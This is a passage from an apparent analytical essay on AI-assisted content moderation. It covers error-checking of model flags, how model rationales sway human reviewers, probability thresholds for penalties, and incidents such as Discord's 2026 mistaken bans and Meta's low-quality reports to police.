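| 50% | about 903 | 4,995 | 15% |
| 79% | about 903 | about 7,892 | 10% |

If the check repeats half of the first model's errors, precision rises only from 8.7% to 15%. The 79% row uses the rate at which fresh answers repeated errors in *Verification Mirage*, and a check that repeated errors that often would be almost useless. To reach 90% precision, the check could pass no more than about 1% of the false flags.

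A platform should choose a checker from a different developer and with a different base architecture, because Kim and colleagues found that models sharing either one made more similar errors. Giving the checker different evidence, such as the original audio instead of the transcript, should also help when the mistake came from converting the content.

As with a filter, the platform needs to measure errors on the posts that reach the check, so it should estimate b from flags that people have judged false.

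### Cost, delay and evidence outside the post

Checking only flagged posts takes much less time than checking every upload. If each check takes ten times as long as the first verdict, checking 10,940 flags adds about 11% to the processing time for a million posts. The proportion is higher when a filter runs first. In the optimistic version of the earlier example, the model judged 25,000 posts and flagged 1,096, so the same check would add 44%.

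A model that writes out its reasoning can take about ten times as long to respond. ARBITER took 0.664 seconds per request, compared with 0.067 seconds for a version without reasoning. Shorter reasoning can reduce the delay. Islam and colleagues cite an earlier study in which unrestricted reasoning increased response time by 170.7%, while reasoning limited to one sentence increased it by 34.9%.

A platform also has to decide what to do when a check does not finish. When the image description failed in Zhang and colleagues' trial, a simpler program compared the picture with the user's rules and blocked close matches. It blocked all 212 posts recorded under this fallback, and users successfully appealed 6.1% of those blocks, compared with 3.4% of the main system's blocks. Such a fallback may be acceptable in a person's own feed, where a mistake hides one post from one reader, but a platform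 deciding on a ban should treat an unfinished check as a failed one.

Stricter checks also miss more violations. In the example above, the second check rejects about 48 true flags, which raises the number of missed violations from 50 to about 98. Checking each element of a rule separately can increase the number missed. If a rule has four elements and the checker correctly confirms each one 95% of the time, independently of the others, only about 81% of real violations will pass all four checks.

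Some violations fail this check because the evidence lies outside the item. When Zhang and colleagues ran their system without the pictures, its ban on inference kept wrongful blocks to six, but the system missed 79 of the 92 posts it should have blocked. The evidence against a "signposting" advertisement is on the site it leads to. A message such as "See you on Saturday, like last time" may be a threat if the sender assaulted the recipient the previous week, but the words alone do not establish that.

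The platform can add the earlier conversation or the linked page to the saved item and run the check again, though this costs more and may subject private messages to further examination. If the evidence is still missing, the checker should return "cannot tell" and pass the case to a person, because clearing the message automatically could leave its recipient in danger.

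## What human review adds and when it fails

A platform can report a decision as "human review" even if the reviewer never saw the original post. A Portuguese-speaking reviewer who plays the video of the woman cutting up a fish will hear the laughter that the transcript left out, and will probably recognise a family joke within seconds. A reviewer who receives only an English transcript, a frame showing the knife and a rationale describing a threat to kill a man will probably approve the removal.

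### Reviewing a case or approving a queue

Human review is meaningful when the reviewer's own judgement decides the case. She needs the original post and the conversation around it, because a transcript or summary may contain the error she is looking for. She needs time to watch the whole video, and enough knowledge of the language and local usage to understand slang and jokes. She must be able to overrule the model without asking permission or missing an hourly target. She also has to decide for herself whether the post breaks the rule, instead of asking whether the model's reason sounds plausible.

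A reviewer who lacks these things is approving the model's decisions without checking them. A platform can detect this by comparing how often reviewers overturn flags with how often the flags are wrong. Suppose staff label a random sample of flagged posts without seeing the model's verdicts and find that 30% of the flags are wrong. Reviewers who overturn about 30% of flags are probably examining the posts, although the platform should check that they overturn the right ones. Reviewers who overturn only 2% are mostly accepting the model's flags without examining the posts. A low overturn rate is not a warning sign by itself, because reviewers would also overturn few flags from a very accurate model.

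### How an explanation sways its reader

Even an incorrect written rationale can change a reviewer's mind. In *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3, now a very old model, argue that a tweet was hateful or that it was not, regardless of which was true. The study used 100 tweets and 2,400 crowdworkers. Three people rated each tweet in each condition from 1 (not hateful) to 5 (hateful). The table gives the average ratings.

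| Explanation shown | Non-hateful tweets | Hateful tweets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.16 | 3.96 |
| Short, arguing "hateful" | 3.64 | 3.94 |
| Short, arguing "not hateful" | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Short, both sides | 3.14 | 3.97 |
| Step by step, arguing "hateful" | 3.25 | 4.39 |
| Step by step, arguing "not hateful" | 2.69 | 3.81 |
| Step by step, both sides | 3.13 | 4.11 |

All five changes of 0.39 or more were statistically significant and went in the direction that GPT-3's explanations supported. A short explanation raised the ratings of non-hateful tweets by almost half a point, the effect that would harm a blameless user.

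The paper's best-known finding is that explanations led people to misclassify roughly 20% of the tweets. A tweet counted as misclassified if the majority label from three raters who saw an explanation differed from the majority label from three who did not. The figure therefore measures disagreement between panels rather than errors against a correct answer, and some labels would have changed anyway. Half the tweets had divided their original annotators. If 70% of people consider a tweet hateful, two random panels of three will reach different majorities about 34% of the time, even without an explanation. The average ratings are better evidence of persuasion than the 20%.

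Showing raters explanations for both sides barely changed their average ratings, but only the step-by-step pairs clearly reduced the number of changed labels. Those pairs averaged 173 words, and 69 of the 300 raters never scrolled to the end. Excluding these 69 raters lowered the number of changed labels further, perhaps partly because people who scroll to the end are more careful anyway.

A newer experiment more strongly supports showing both sides. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) asked 450 members of the public in Germany to report illegal posts on an imitation social network and choose the law each post broke. Some worked without AI, some received one suggested law with reasons, and others received arguments for and against several laws. Everyone with AI help received correct advice on one post and wrong advice on another.

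| | One suggestion with reasons | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choice when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Correct choice when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The difference when the AI was right could be due to chance. Wrong advice did the most damage when it named a law similar to the correct one, and the balanced format helped most in those cases.

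But all the posts people classified were illegal, so the experiment does not show whether balanced arguments would protect a harmless post. The balanced arguments did not make people more lenient. When the AI suggested a related but overly broad law, 91.7% of people who saw both sides chose a severe action, compared with 81.5% of those who saw one suggestion. This difference was not statistically significant.

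### What happened with professional moderators

Crowdworkers may be easier to persuade than people who apply a platform's rules every day. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) tested 25 experienced Snapchat moderators, who each judged 2,400 posts. A third of the posts came with no explanation, a third with the general text of the rule, and a third with coloured tags on the words that mattered. In the coach's caption, such tags might mark "kill" as a threat and "them" as its target.

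The tags saved moderators 1.34 seconds a post, or 7.4% of the average 18.14 seconds. The general text saved no time, and in a later survey 12% of the moderators said they had ignored it. Accuracy did not change significantly with either, even on harmless posts or on posts with wrong explanations.

That is reassuring, but it does not establish that a generative model's rationales are safe to show. Calabrese and colleagues found the best published model for the task too inaccurate, so they took explanations from a human-annotated dataset, edited them and planted errors. The 7.4% saving therefore shows what mostly correct explanations can do. Because 90% of the posts broke the rules, a moderator who approved every flag would have scored 90%. Without explanations, the 25 moderators scored between 73% and 92%. Overall accuracy in such a queue is a poor measure of whether people are thinking, so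 the separate result for harmless posts is more useful.

The tags may have done no harm because they were easy to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 participants, which found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. A reviewer can quickly check whether "them" refers to the children, but checking a paragraph about the coach's likely intentions takes longer than reading his caption. If a platform shows reviewers a rationale, each claim in it should point to the words or the seconds of video that support it.

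### The errors that reviewers overlook

Some errors are much easier to notice than others. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,784 crowdworkers checked figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had planted the mistakes. People rejected 82% of misspelled figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong part of the table, but only 31% of those that were wrong under the task's rules.

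Emissions tables differ greatly from social media posts, and trained moderators know their rules better than these participants did. Still, the pattern suggests that a reviewer in the coach's case would notice an invented quotation more readily than a rule wrongly applied to a sporting boast.

The effort of disagreeing also affects how many errors people catch. Participants who had to supply the right figure after rejecting a wrong one rejected fewer wrong figures. Overall accuracy did not suffer, because they also rejected fewer correct figures, but the two kinds of mistake are not equally serious for an accused user. A moderation tool that lets reviewers approve the model's decision with one click but requires a written reason to overrule it would push them towards approval. The platform should require the same effort for both.

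A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it. Those who spent longer missed fewer errors once the researchers adjusted for age, sex and other differences, but the simple correlation between time and accuracy was close to zero.

### People and models on the same videos

Whether a person adds anything also depends on how good the model is. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared six models with professional reviewers on 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. The videos covered drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and war; and content for children. The researchers work at Zefr, a brand safety company, which works to keep ads away from videos that advertisers consider unsuitable. Here are the results for the reviewers and five of the models.

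| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | $974 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.91 | $56 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.91 | $28 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 | $25 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.87 | $419 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 | $459 |

Gemini-2.0-Flash found slightly more of the unsuitable videos than the reviewers did. But its precision implies that it wrongly flagged about 23% of the suitable ones, compared with about 2% for the reviewers. All six models flagged a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content, and two did the same with a lawn-care company's video titled "grass dealer".

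The comparison favours the reviewers because their labels served as the correct answers. A senior colleague checked a sample and corrected mistakes, and the reviewers' score comes from that check. In one case, a reviewer cleared a video about a fictional serial killer that all six models had classified correctly. If the senior colleague had shared a reviewer's misreading, the study would have marked the models' correct answers as errors. The reviewers also had the videos themselves, while the GPT and Llama models had only still frames and a Whisper transcript. All the models are now old. They answered only yes or no, so the study contains no evidence about their rationales.

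Meta's internal tests favoured its AI tools over people, but the tasks and the models were different.

Human review can improve accuracy even when the AI is more accurate on average. In a Google DeepMind study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), crowdworkers and an AI system judged whether 1,918 sentences written by the Gemini model were accurate. The AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%. The researchers measured the AI's confidence by how many of up to 50 runs agreed. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 0.62 or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of the crowdworkers. Sending just those sentences to people raised accuracy on the whole set from 87.7% to 89.3%.

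### What the reviewer sees, and when

Jain and colleagues also varied what people saw while judging the uncertain sentences. Showing search results and selected quotations, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the AI had judged correctly. This evidence did not lower accuracy on sentences the AI had judged wrongly, where people scored 64.0% with it and 61.5% without it. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% where the AI was right, but made people significantly less accurate than unaided raters where it was wrong. With evidence alone and a majority vote, accuracy on all 1,918 sentences reached 91.3%.

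For the coach's video, the equivalent would be a screen that highlights "kill them on Saturday" in the caption and displays the rule on threats, but leaves out the word "violation". The highlighting may still lead a reviewer to overlook "Proud of these kids", so the screen should show the whole caption.

The benefit disappeared as people gained experience. In a later round, individual raters were right 82.7% of the time without help, and the evidence no longer improved their results on the uncertain sentences. The full display, with the AI's verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than no help. Professional moderators are presumably closer to these practised raters than to beginners. Calabrese and colleagues found no loss of accuracy among the professional moderators they studied, but the tags they tested contained far less argument than a full display of reasoning.

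Another design has the reviewer record a judgement before seeing the model's answer. According to *AI Watchdog*, this kind of procedure has reduced over-reliance more dependably than explanations have in tasks with a single decision. But in a study of 373 people assessing the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, three procedures meant to slow people down all failed to reduce bias. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome.

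What reviewers see after making a first judgement also matters. In one experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), seeing the AI's answer made people more accurate. Adding an explanation made them more confident but did not improve their accuracy further. On law school admission test questions, however, explanations from an LLM helped people most in recovering from the AI's mistakes. A platform would have to test which pattern holds for its own cases.

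When reviewers judge posts before seeing the model's verdict, their first judgements can also serve as labels for measuring its precision. Ordinary review can then supply much of the data needed, provided the queue also includes some posts that the model cleared.

### Second reviewers and planted errors

When violations are rare, one careful reviewer may not remove enough false flags. In the earlier example of one million posts, the model produced 950 true flags and 9,990 false ones. If a reviewer upholds 90% of the true flags and wrongly upholds 20% of the false ones, 855 true and 1,998 false flags remain, a precision of 30%. If the platform acts only when two such reviewers both uphold a flag, and they make their mistakes independently, about 770 true and 400 false flags remain. Precision rises to 66%, but about 19% of the violations the model caught now go unpenalized, compared with 10%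 under one reviewer.

Two people who read the same false rationale are unlikely to make independent mistakes, so the second reviewer should see neither the rationale nor the first reviewer's decision. Jain and colleagues provide some support for combining independent judgements. Majority votes, based on about five or six ratings a sentence, raised unaided accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%. Requiring two people to agree before a grave accusation, such as a report to the police, is a different rule, and none of these experiments tested it. The argument for it rests on the arithmetic and on how much a false accusation harms the user.

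A platform can plant test cases to check whether reviewers are still paying attention. Staff choose posts that independent labellers have judged harmless, attach a "violation" verdict and a plausible false rationale, and place them in the queue with the penalty switched off. If a reviewer misses 20% of 50 such cases, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points, which is precise enough to identify someone who approves every verdict but not to rank two careful reviewers. The tests should include misapplied rules and wrong targets as well as invented quotations, because Beck and colleagues found a large gap between easy and difficult errors.

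Beck's and Calabrese's teams both planted errors in experiments rather than in a platform's live queue. In Beck's experiment, people who saw three wrong suggestions at the start were no better at finding later mistakes. Planted errors may therefore measure reviewers' attention without improving it, unless the platform also tells reviewers what they missed.

### The case against routine review

The most obvious objection to human review is volume. Levi and colleagues' reviewers cost about 65 cents a video, compared with about 2 cents for the cheapest models, and they watched at most the first minute. In the earlier example of a platform with 100 million uploads a day, the model sent 1.25 million videos a day to human reviewers, which would cost about $810,000 a day at 65 cents each.

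Human moderators are also inconsistent. The 25 Snapchat moderators differed in speed as well as accuracy, with the fastest averaging 6.6 seconds a post and the slowest 45 seconds. Calabrese and colleagues cite earlier research in which non-professional moderators changed their opinion of a post over time without any new information. A user's penalty may therefore depend on who reviews the case and when.

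Review can also harm reviewers by exposing them to disturbing material. Levi and colleagues cite research documenting the effects of this exposure on moderators' well-being. If a person must approve every removal, a genuine threat or a video of abuse can spread while it awaits review.

These objections are strong against sending every flag to a person, but a platform can reserve human review for uncertain or severe cases. Jain and colleagues got their improvement by sending people only 15% of the sentences. If 1% of the 1.25 million videos could lead to a permanent ban or a police report, having two people review each one would cost about $16,000 a day at the same price, or several times that if grave cases take longer. The delay matters less if the platform hides a dangerous post immediately but waits for human review before punishing the account.

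A model can assign high confidence to a claim it invented, so a person should review every severe penalty, whatever the confidence score. Reviewing is harder on staff when software handles the mild cases, because violence and abuse then make up a larger share of each reviewer's work. If a platform cuts its review teams as the queue shrinks, each remaining reviewer has to view more of that material. Platforms therefore need to limit how long each person spends on it and keep enough reviewers in each language to share the work.

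## Matching the penalty to the strength of the evidence

Even a careful reviewer will sometimes conclude only that a post probably breaks a rule. Whether that is enough depends on what the platform plans to do. A one-in-three chance of a violation may justify putting a warning label on a video, but not reporting the person who posted it to the police.

### A threshold for acting

Let p be the probability that a post breaks a rule, W the harm of acting against a user who broke no rule, and M the harm of failing to act against a real violation. Acting has an expected harm of (1 − p)W, and leaving the post alone has an expected harm of pM. Acting is better when

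(1 − p)W < pM, which rearranges to p > W / (W + M)

If a wrongful ban does nine times as much harm as a missed violation (W = 9, M = 1), the platform should ban only when p is above 90%. If the action is a two-day hold on new uploads, with W = 0.5, the threshold falls to 33%.

The value of p has to come from labelled cases, not from the model's own score. The threshold also applies to each case rather than to the average. Suppose a platform bans 1,000 users, and the probability of a violation is 99% in 800 of the cases and 54% in the other 200. The average is 90%, so the bans appear to meet the threshold, but 200 people have lost their accounts when a violation was only slightly more likely than not.

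The harder problem is choosing W and M, because nobody has measured them. Losing an account does more harm to a woman who sells fish through it than to someone who rarely logs in. Platforms also have a reason to set W too low, since users bear most of the harm of a wrongful ban, while a missed violation can bring the company bad publicity or a fine. A platform should therefore write down the values it chooses and have people outside the enforcement team review them. Small errors in the values don't change the threshold much, since even halving W from 9 to 4.5 lowers it only from 90% to 82%.

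### Grave accusations on weak evidence

A very large M changes the threshold much more, which raises a serious objection. Missing a case of child abuse is far worse than missing spam. If M is 100 and W is still 9, the threshold for a ban falls to 8.3%. In the earlier example of one million posts, 8.7% of the model's flags were correct, so under the rule, the platform would ban everyone the model flagged. If each flag concerned a different user, that would mean 10,940 bans, 9,990 of them wrongful.

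Part of the answer is that W also rises with the seriousness of the accusation. A user wrongly banned for child abuse suffers more than one wrongly banned for spam. If W is 90 instead of 9, the threshold becomes 47%.

The larger mistake is to compare a ban only with doing nothing. Each available action has its own W and M, because actions differ in how much they harm blameless users and how much harm by guilty users they prevent. Suppose a real violation would do 100 units of harm if the platform did nothing. A short hold during human review prevents 95 of those units if the user is guilty and does 0.5 units of harm if the user is blameless. A ban prevents all 100 if the user is guilty and does 9 units of harm if the user is blameless. The table gives the expected harm of each choice.

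| Probability of a violation | Do nothing | Hold | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.7% | 8.7 | 0.9 | 8.2 |
| 50% | 50 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| 95% | 95 | 4.8 | 0.5 |

At 8.7%, a ban is slightly better than doing nothing, but a hold is about nine times better than either. A ban becomes the best choice only when its extra benefit outweighs its extra harm to blameless users:

p > (9 − 0.5) / ((9 − 0.5) + 5) = 63%

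If W is 90 for the ban, the threshold is about 95%. So once a hold is available, a grave accusation can require stronger evidence for a ban, even though very weak evidence is enough to justify a hold. A hold also gives a reviewer time to examine the case, after which p will usually be much closer to 0 or 1.

This reply works only if the hold is short. If the harm to a blameless user is 0.25 per day, a two-day hold does 0.5 in total, but a 36-day hold does 9, as much as the ban. Every hold therefore needs an end date. In mild cases the software can lift the hold on that date. In serious cases it should instead alert a senior reviewer, who has to release the account or record a reason for extending the hold.

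### Rights as a limit

Some people would reject this whole calculation on the grounds that a blameless user has a right not to be punished. In their view, a platform may not override that right just because punishing her would do more good than harm on average. Criminal courts do not accept weaker proof for more serious crimes. They demand proof beyond reasonable doubt even for murder, although wrongly acquitting a murderer can be disastrous.

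A defender of the threshold can answer that any standard short of certainty will lead to some wrongful punishment. A court that convicts only when it is at least 99% sure of guilt still convicts some innocent people. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. That seems to correspond to W = 10 and M = 1, which gives a threshold of 91%.

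That answer does not fully meet the objection. A court that convicts after a fair trial believes the defendant is guilty, whereas a platform that bans everyone whose p is 8.7% knows that about nine in ten of them have done nothing wrong. The formula also does not distinguish between kinds of evidence. If 95% of the accounts created through a certain network belong to spammers, p is 95% for every one of those accounts, including one whose owner has posted only photographs of her garden. Banning her for the behaviour of others seems unfair even though p is high.

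The legal comparison does leave room for temporary measures. Police can arrest a suspect on much weaker evidence than a court needs to convict. A platform could likewise use the threshold rule for protective steps, such as a hold, but require a fixed minimum of evidence for punishments, whatever the value of M. That minimum should include evidence about the user's own conduct. People who receive threats also have rights, and a hold protects them while the platform gathers that evidence.

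### A ladder of penalties

The following ladder combines the threshold rule with such minimums. Its percentages assume that M is 1 and that W is 0.25 for a label, 0.5 for reduced reach or a hold, 2 for removal, 4 for suspension and 9 for a ban. These percentages are illustrative, and a platform would need to set its own.

| Step | Can the platform undo it? | Evidence required | Who may authorise it |
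|---|---|---|---|
| Warning label | Yes, except for people who have already read it | Above 20% | Software |
| Reduced reach | Partly, since the lost audience may not return | Above 33% | Software, with an end date |
| Upload hold | Yes, if it is short | Above 33%, or less if the possible harm is grave | Software, for up to two days |
| Removal of a post | Mostly, though a restored post may no longer be timely | Above 67%, and the post supports every claim the verdict needs | Software for mild rules, otherwise one reviewer |
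| Suspension | Partly, since lost income and contacts may not return | Above 80%, after a person has examined the post in context | One reviewer |
| Permanent ban | Only while the account's data survives | Above 90%, with no plausible innocent reading and no sign that someone else controlled the account | Two reviewers working separately |
| Data deletion | No | The ban is final and no investigation needs the data | A senior employee, after a fixed delay |
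| Report to the police | No, because a correction may arrive after the police have acted | A person has viewed the original material and found an apparent crime or a danger to life | Two trained reviewers, or one in an emergency |

The platform does not have to take the steps in order. If a user makes a credible threat to kill someone that evening, the platform should contact the police immediately and keep the account's data as evidence. The harm a step can do also depends on how the platform carries it out. "This video contains a knife" is a mild label for the fish video, but "This video promotes violence" would be a public accusation, with a much higher W.

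A model that misreads the fishmonger's knife in one video may misread it in every video. Before banning someone for repeated strikes, a reviewer should therefore check that the strikes do not all result from the same mistake.

### How Discord's hold became a ban

A platform can choose a mild penalty and still impose a severe one by accident. Discord, a chat platform with more than 200 million monthly users, did this between May and July 2026. Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* and articles in other outlets reported that the company's software compared uploads with known harmful material. Discord acknowledged that this method produces false positives and said that its safety staff therefore review every flag before the platform acts. The software was supposed to pause the user's uploads during the review.

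A bug made the software ban the account instead. Discord's staff then reviewed the flagged images and correctly cleared the users, but according to GMX, the same bug stopped the software from lifting the bans.

The wrongly flagged images included chessboards, game textures and inventory screens from Minecraft. Dellinger (2026) reports in *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images* that one user claimed Discord had flagged a Minecraft screenshot as child sexual abuse material and permanently suspended the account.

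In its public explanation, Discord counted about 8,200 affected accounts from May until the week before, plus 200 more over the most recent weekend, for a total of about 8,400. Stanislav Vishnevskiy, Discord's chief technology officer, gave a slightly lower count of about 8,000 plus 200, according to The Verge's *Discord accidentally banned over 8,000 people for posting grids*. He said that only the 200 had posted "grid-like" pictures, while the other 8,000 had posted "other benign images". His statement therefore doesn't support headlines that attribute all the bans to grids.

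The reports describe image matching, not a generative model. PetaPixel's *Discord Banned Around 8,200 Users for Posting Inoffensive Images of Grids* (2026) suggests that the method may have been perceptual hashing, citing a Reddit user's comment that such systems often use it. Perceptual hashing typically turns a picture grey, shrinks it, divides it into squares and records how bright each square is compared with its neighbours. Two unrelated pictures with regular light and dark squares could produce similar records, which might explain the 200 grids but not the other 8,000 images.

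OECD's *Discord AI Moderation Bug Wrongfully Bans Over 8,000 Users* (2026), a summary labelled as AI-generated, blames the bans on a bug in Discord's "AI moderation system" and claims that the flags bypassed human review. According to Discord's statement, staff had reviewed and cleared the accounts, which contradicts the second claim. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026) is more careful and attributes the bans to a bug that turned temporary restrictions into bans and kept accounts from being restored automatically.

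Discord had chosen an action with a low W, which weak evidence can justify under the threshold rule, but its software carried out one with a high W. If the hold had worked, most of these users would probably have been unable to upload for a short time. A more accurate matching system would have harmed fewer users, but the remaining false positives would still have led to bans.

Discord said that it had restored everyone's account and admitted, "We should have caught this sooner." According to Windows Central, X users disputed that all the accounts were back in a community note, a correction that users can add to a post.

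### Tumblr's mistaken bans

The blogging site Tumblr made a smaller error in March 2026. *An automated moderation error left Tumblr users panicked* (Bonifield, 2026), published in The Verge, reported that an automated system had banned dozens of accounts in one afternoon. Tumblr's owner, Automattic, said the total was below 200 and acknowledged that many of the bans were mistakes. It restored those accounts and disabled the system while working on improvements. The article does not identify the type of system, so the incident cannot be counted as an error by a generative model.

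Many of the people who contacted The Verge said the bans disproportionately affected trans women. Automattic agreed that some trans users were among those wrongly flagged but said there was "no evidence" of a disproportionate effect. Neither side gave figures that would settle the matter. Tumblr had faced a related complaint before, over a ban on adult content that its previous owner introduced in 2018. In 2022 the site settled discrimination allegations with New York City's human rights commission, and the settlement required a review of its moderation algorithms.

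Fewer than 200 bans would hardly change a platform's average error rate, but if the mistakes did fall mainly on one group, its members would face a much higher risk than average. A platform should therefore look at who is affected as well as how many. It often does not know its users' gender identity, so it may have to rely on complaints or an independent study.

### Reports to the police

A report to the police can do more harm than a ban, and the platform cannot control what happens afterwards. In the United States, platforms must report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes the reports to police units. Evidence about the quality of Meta's reports emerged in 2026, when New Mexico took the company to trial over harm to children on its platforms.

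*New Mexico jury hears about child sexual exploitation on Meta Platforms* (Hughes, 2026) describes testimony by Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's division for exploited children. She said that Meta had repeatedly reported viral content and memes. She also said that when accounts had been hacked, Meta's reports linked the material only to the original owners, which led the police to dead ends. In such a case, a platform can correctly judge the content illegal and still report the wrong person. Evidence that a picture is illegal is therefore not enough to accuse the owner of the account that posted it.

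McNulty said that about two-thirds of the country's specialist police units at one time would not accept Meta's reports because of their poor quality. She had raised the problem with the company in 2023. She also said that the reports had improved over the past two years or so. In May 2026, however, an executive of a child protection organisation told the judge about "ongoing quality issues" (Salvatore, 2026, *Meta's Exploitation Reporting Needs Work, NM Judge Told*).

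Jonathan Talley, who commands New Mexico's unit for internet crimes against children, called the majority of Meta's reports "junk tips". His testimony appears in New Mexico's First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), issued in August. In its findings on these tips, the court criticises Meta for sending them without human review but does not identify the software involved. It could have been a matching tool, a classifier or an LLM, so the testimony is evidence about unreviewed tips rather than invented descriptions.

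Useless reports can also harm children. An agent in the same unit testified that the unit receives dozens of reports a month about the sextortion of New Mexico victims on Instagram, in which someone typically threatens to publish a child's intimate pictures unless the child pays. Another witness said that the state's police lack the resources to investigate all the reports fully. Officers who spend time on a reported meme have less time for those cases. The W of a mistaken report therefore includes harm to children as well as to the person it accuses, which weakens the argument that platforms should report on slight suspicion to protect children.

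Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, testified that the company sometimes sent too many potentially useless tips because of federal reporting requirements (Hughes and Dinzeo, 2026, *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial*). This explanation has some merit, since a company can face a penalty for knowingly failing to report and so has good reason to report doubtful cases. But McNulty pointed out that the law leaves platforms some choice about what a report contains. The duty to report can explain a large volume of tips, but it does not by itself explain why Meta sent so many without anyone looking at the material first.

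### Why it matters that a person looked

Whether an employee viewed a file can also determine what the police may do with it. The Fourth Amendment generally requires the US government to get a warrant before a search, but it does not restrict private companies. If a company has already searched something, officers may usually repeat that search without a warrant, but they may not go further than the company did.

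In United States v. Wilson (2021), Google's software matched four email attachments to images that company employees had classified as child sexual abuse. No one at Google opened the attachments before the company reported them, and a police officer then viewed them without a warrant. The federal appeals court for the western states ruled that the officer's viewing violated the Fourth Amendment. His search went further than Google's because he saw what the files contained, while the software had established only that they matched known images.

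Other federal appeals courts have reached the opposite conclusion about matched files, partly because a precise match leaves almost no doubt about what the officer will see. That reasoning would be much harder to apply when a classifier or generative model judges a new image. In Wilson's case, someone at Google had looked at another copy of each picture. But if a model flags a new image and the platform forwards it without review, the officer may be the first person to find out whether the description is true.

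Wilson does not cover New Mexico, where investigators follow an earlier decision, United States v. Ackerman (2016), and get a warrant before opening tips that no employee has reviewed. Talley testified that about 75% of Meta's tips for the state needed a warrant, a higher rate than for any other platform. Skipping human review may therefore get a report to the police sooner but delay when an officer can open it.

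A platform's report should state whether a person viewed the whole file, how the software detected it, and whether there are signs that someone had taken over the account. It should leave out the model's rationale unless a person has confirmed each claim in it. Otherwise an officer might copy an invented detail into a warrant application, and a judge could not easily spot it.

### Releasing a system without mass bans

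Platforms can limit the damage from errors like Discord's by testing the software that applies penalties as thoroughly as the model that judges posts. In a trial run, the new system processes live posts and records the penalties it would impose, while the existing system still makes the decisions. Staff then check a random sample. If they find no mistakes in 300 proposed bans, the true error rate is probably below 1%.

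The trial has to include every step up to the penalty. Discord already expected its matching system to make mistakes, so a test of the matching alone would have missed the bug. In a better test, engineers would upload a harmless image that triggers a flag, have a reviewer clear it, and confirm that the account can upload again. One such test would have exposed the bug if it affected every cleared account, but engineers would have needed to repeat the test under different conditions if it affected only some.

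After the trial, the platform can apply the new system to a small random share of accounts and expand it in stages. On a platform with 200 million users, a fault that wrongly bans one user in 10,000 would affect 20,000 people if the system launched for all accounts at once, but about 200 if it launched for 1% of them. Each stage has to last long enough for wrongly banned users to complain and for staff to examine the complaints. The sample should include enough users of each language.

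An alarm on sudden rises in bans could have caught Tumblr's error within hours, but it might have missed most of Discord's. If the 8,200 earlier bans were spread evenly over about nine weeks, they came to about 130 a day, which could look normal on such a large platform. A more reliable check would count accounts that remain banned after a reviewer has cleared them. That number should always be zero, so even one case is worth investigating. The software can also look for bans with no matching reviewer decision.

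A sudden rise in bans may be justified if thousands of spam accounts are attacking the platform. The response to an alarm should therefore be a stop switch that turns new bans into short holds, so that real spammers remain restricted while staff investigate. The moderator on duty should be able to use the switch without waiting for an engineer to change the code. Staff should rehearse using it to check that it disables the right system before an emergency occurs.

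A platform should wait long after a ban before deleting the user's data. Some of Discord's wrongful bans had been in place for weeks when the company acknowledged the problem. A platform that erased banned users' data after 30 days could discover such an error too late to restore their accounts. Keeping the data longer reduces privacy, especially for people who want it gone. The platform can restrict staff access to the data and let users choose earlier deletion, after warning them that this makes the ban impossible to undo.

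Finally, the platform needs a way to reverse thousands of penalties at once. Each penalty record should include the version of the software that imposed it and the state of the account beforehand. Engineers can then find everyone affected by a faulty version, including users who never complained. Besides unlocking the accounts, the software has to restore posts, followers, group memberships and purchases, and cancel any strikes. If the platform has shared the accusation with another company or the police, it has to send them a correction.

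Wrong verdicts can also remain in less visible places, such as the labelled examples used to train the next model. Unless engineers remove them, that model may learn to flag the same harmless images. Engineers should practise the whole procedure on test accounts, then check a random sample of restored users after a real incident. A platform in Discord's position could use this sample to test its claim that everyone has their account back.

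## Notice, reasons and appeal

A platform can reverse a mistake only once someone notices it, and the banned user is often the person best able to notice it. The coach knows which team his players were facing on Saturday, while a reviewer may not. But he can use that knowledge only if the platform tells him that it took "them" to mean the children in his video.

### A notice the coach can answer

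Suppose the platform bans him and sends this message: "Your account has been permanently disabled because it doesn't follow our safety rules." He might search years of team photographs for anything indecent and never think of the caption. If he appeals, he can only write that he would never hurt a child, which a guilty person would also write.

Here is a usable notice for the same ban:

| Part | Text |
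|---|---|
| Item | Your video of 12 May, posted at 18:40 from the phone you usually use, with the caption "Proud of these kids. We're going to kill them on Saturday". You can view and download a saved copy. |
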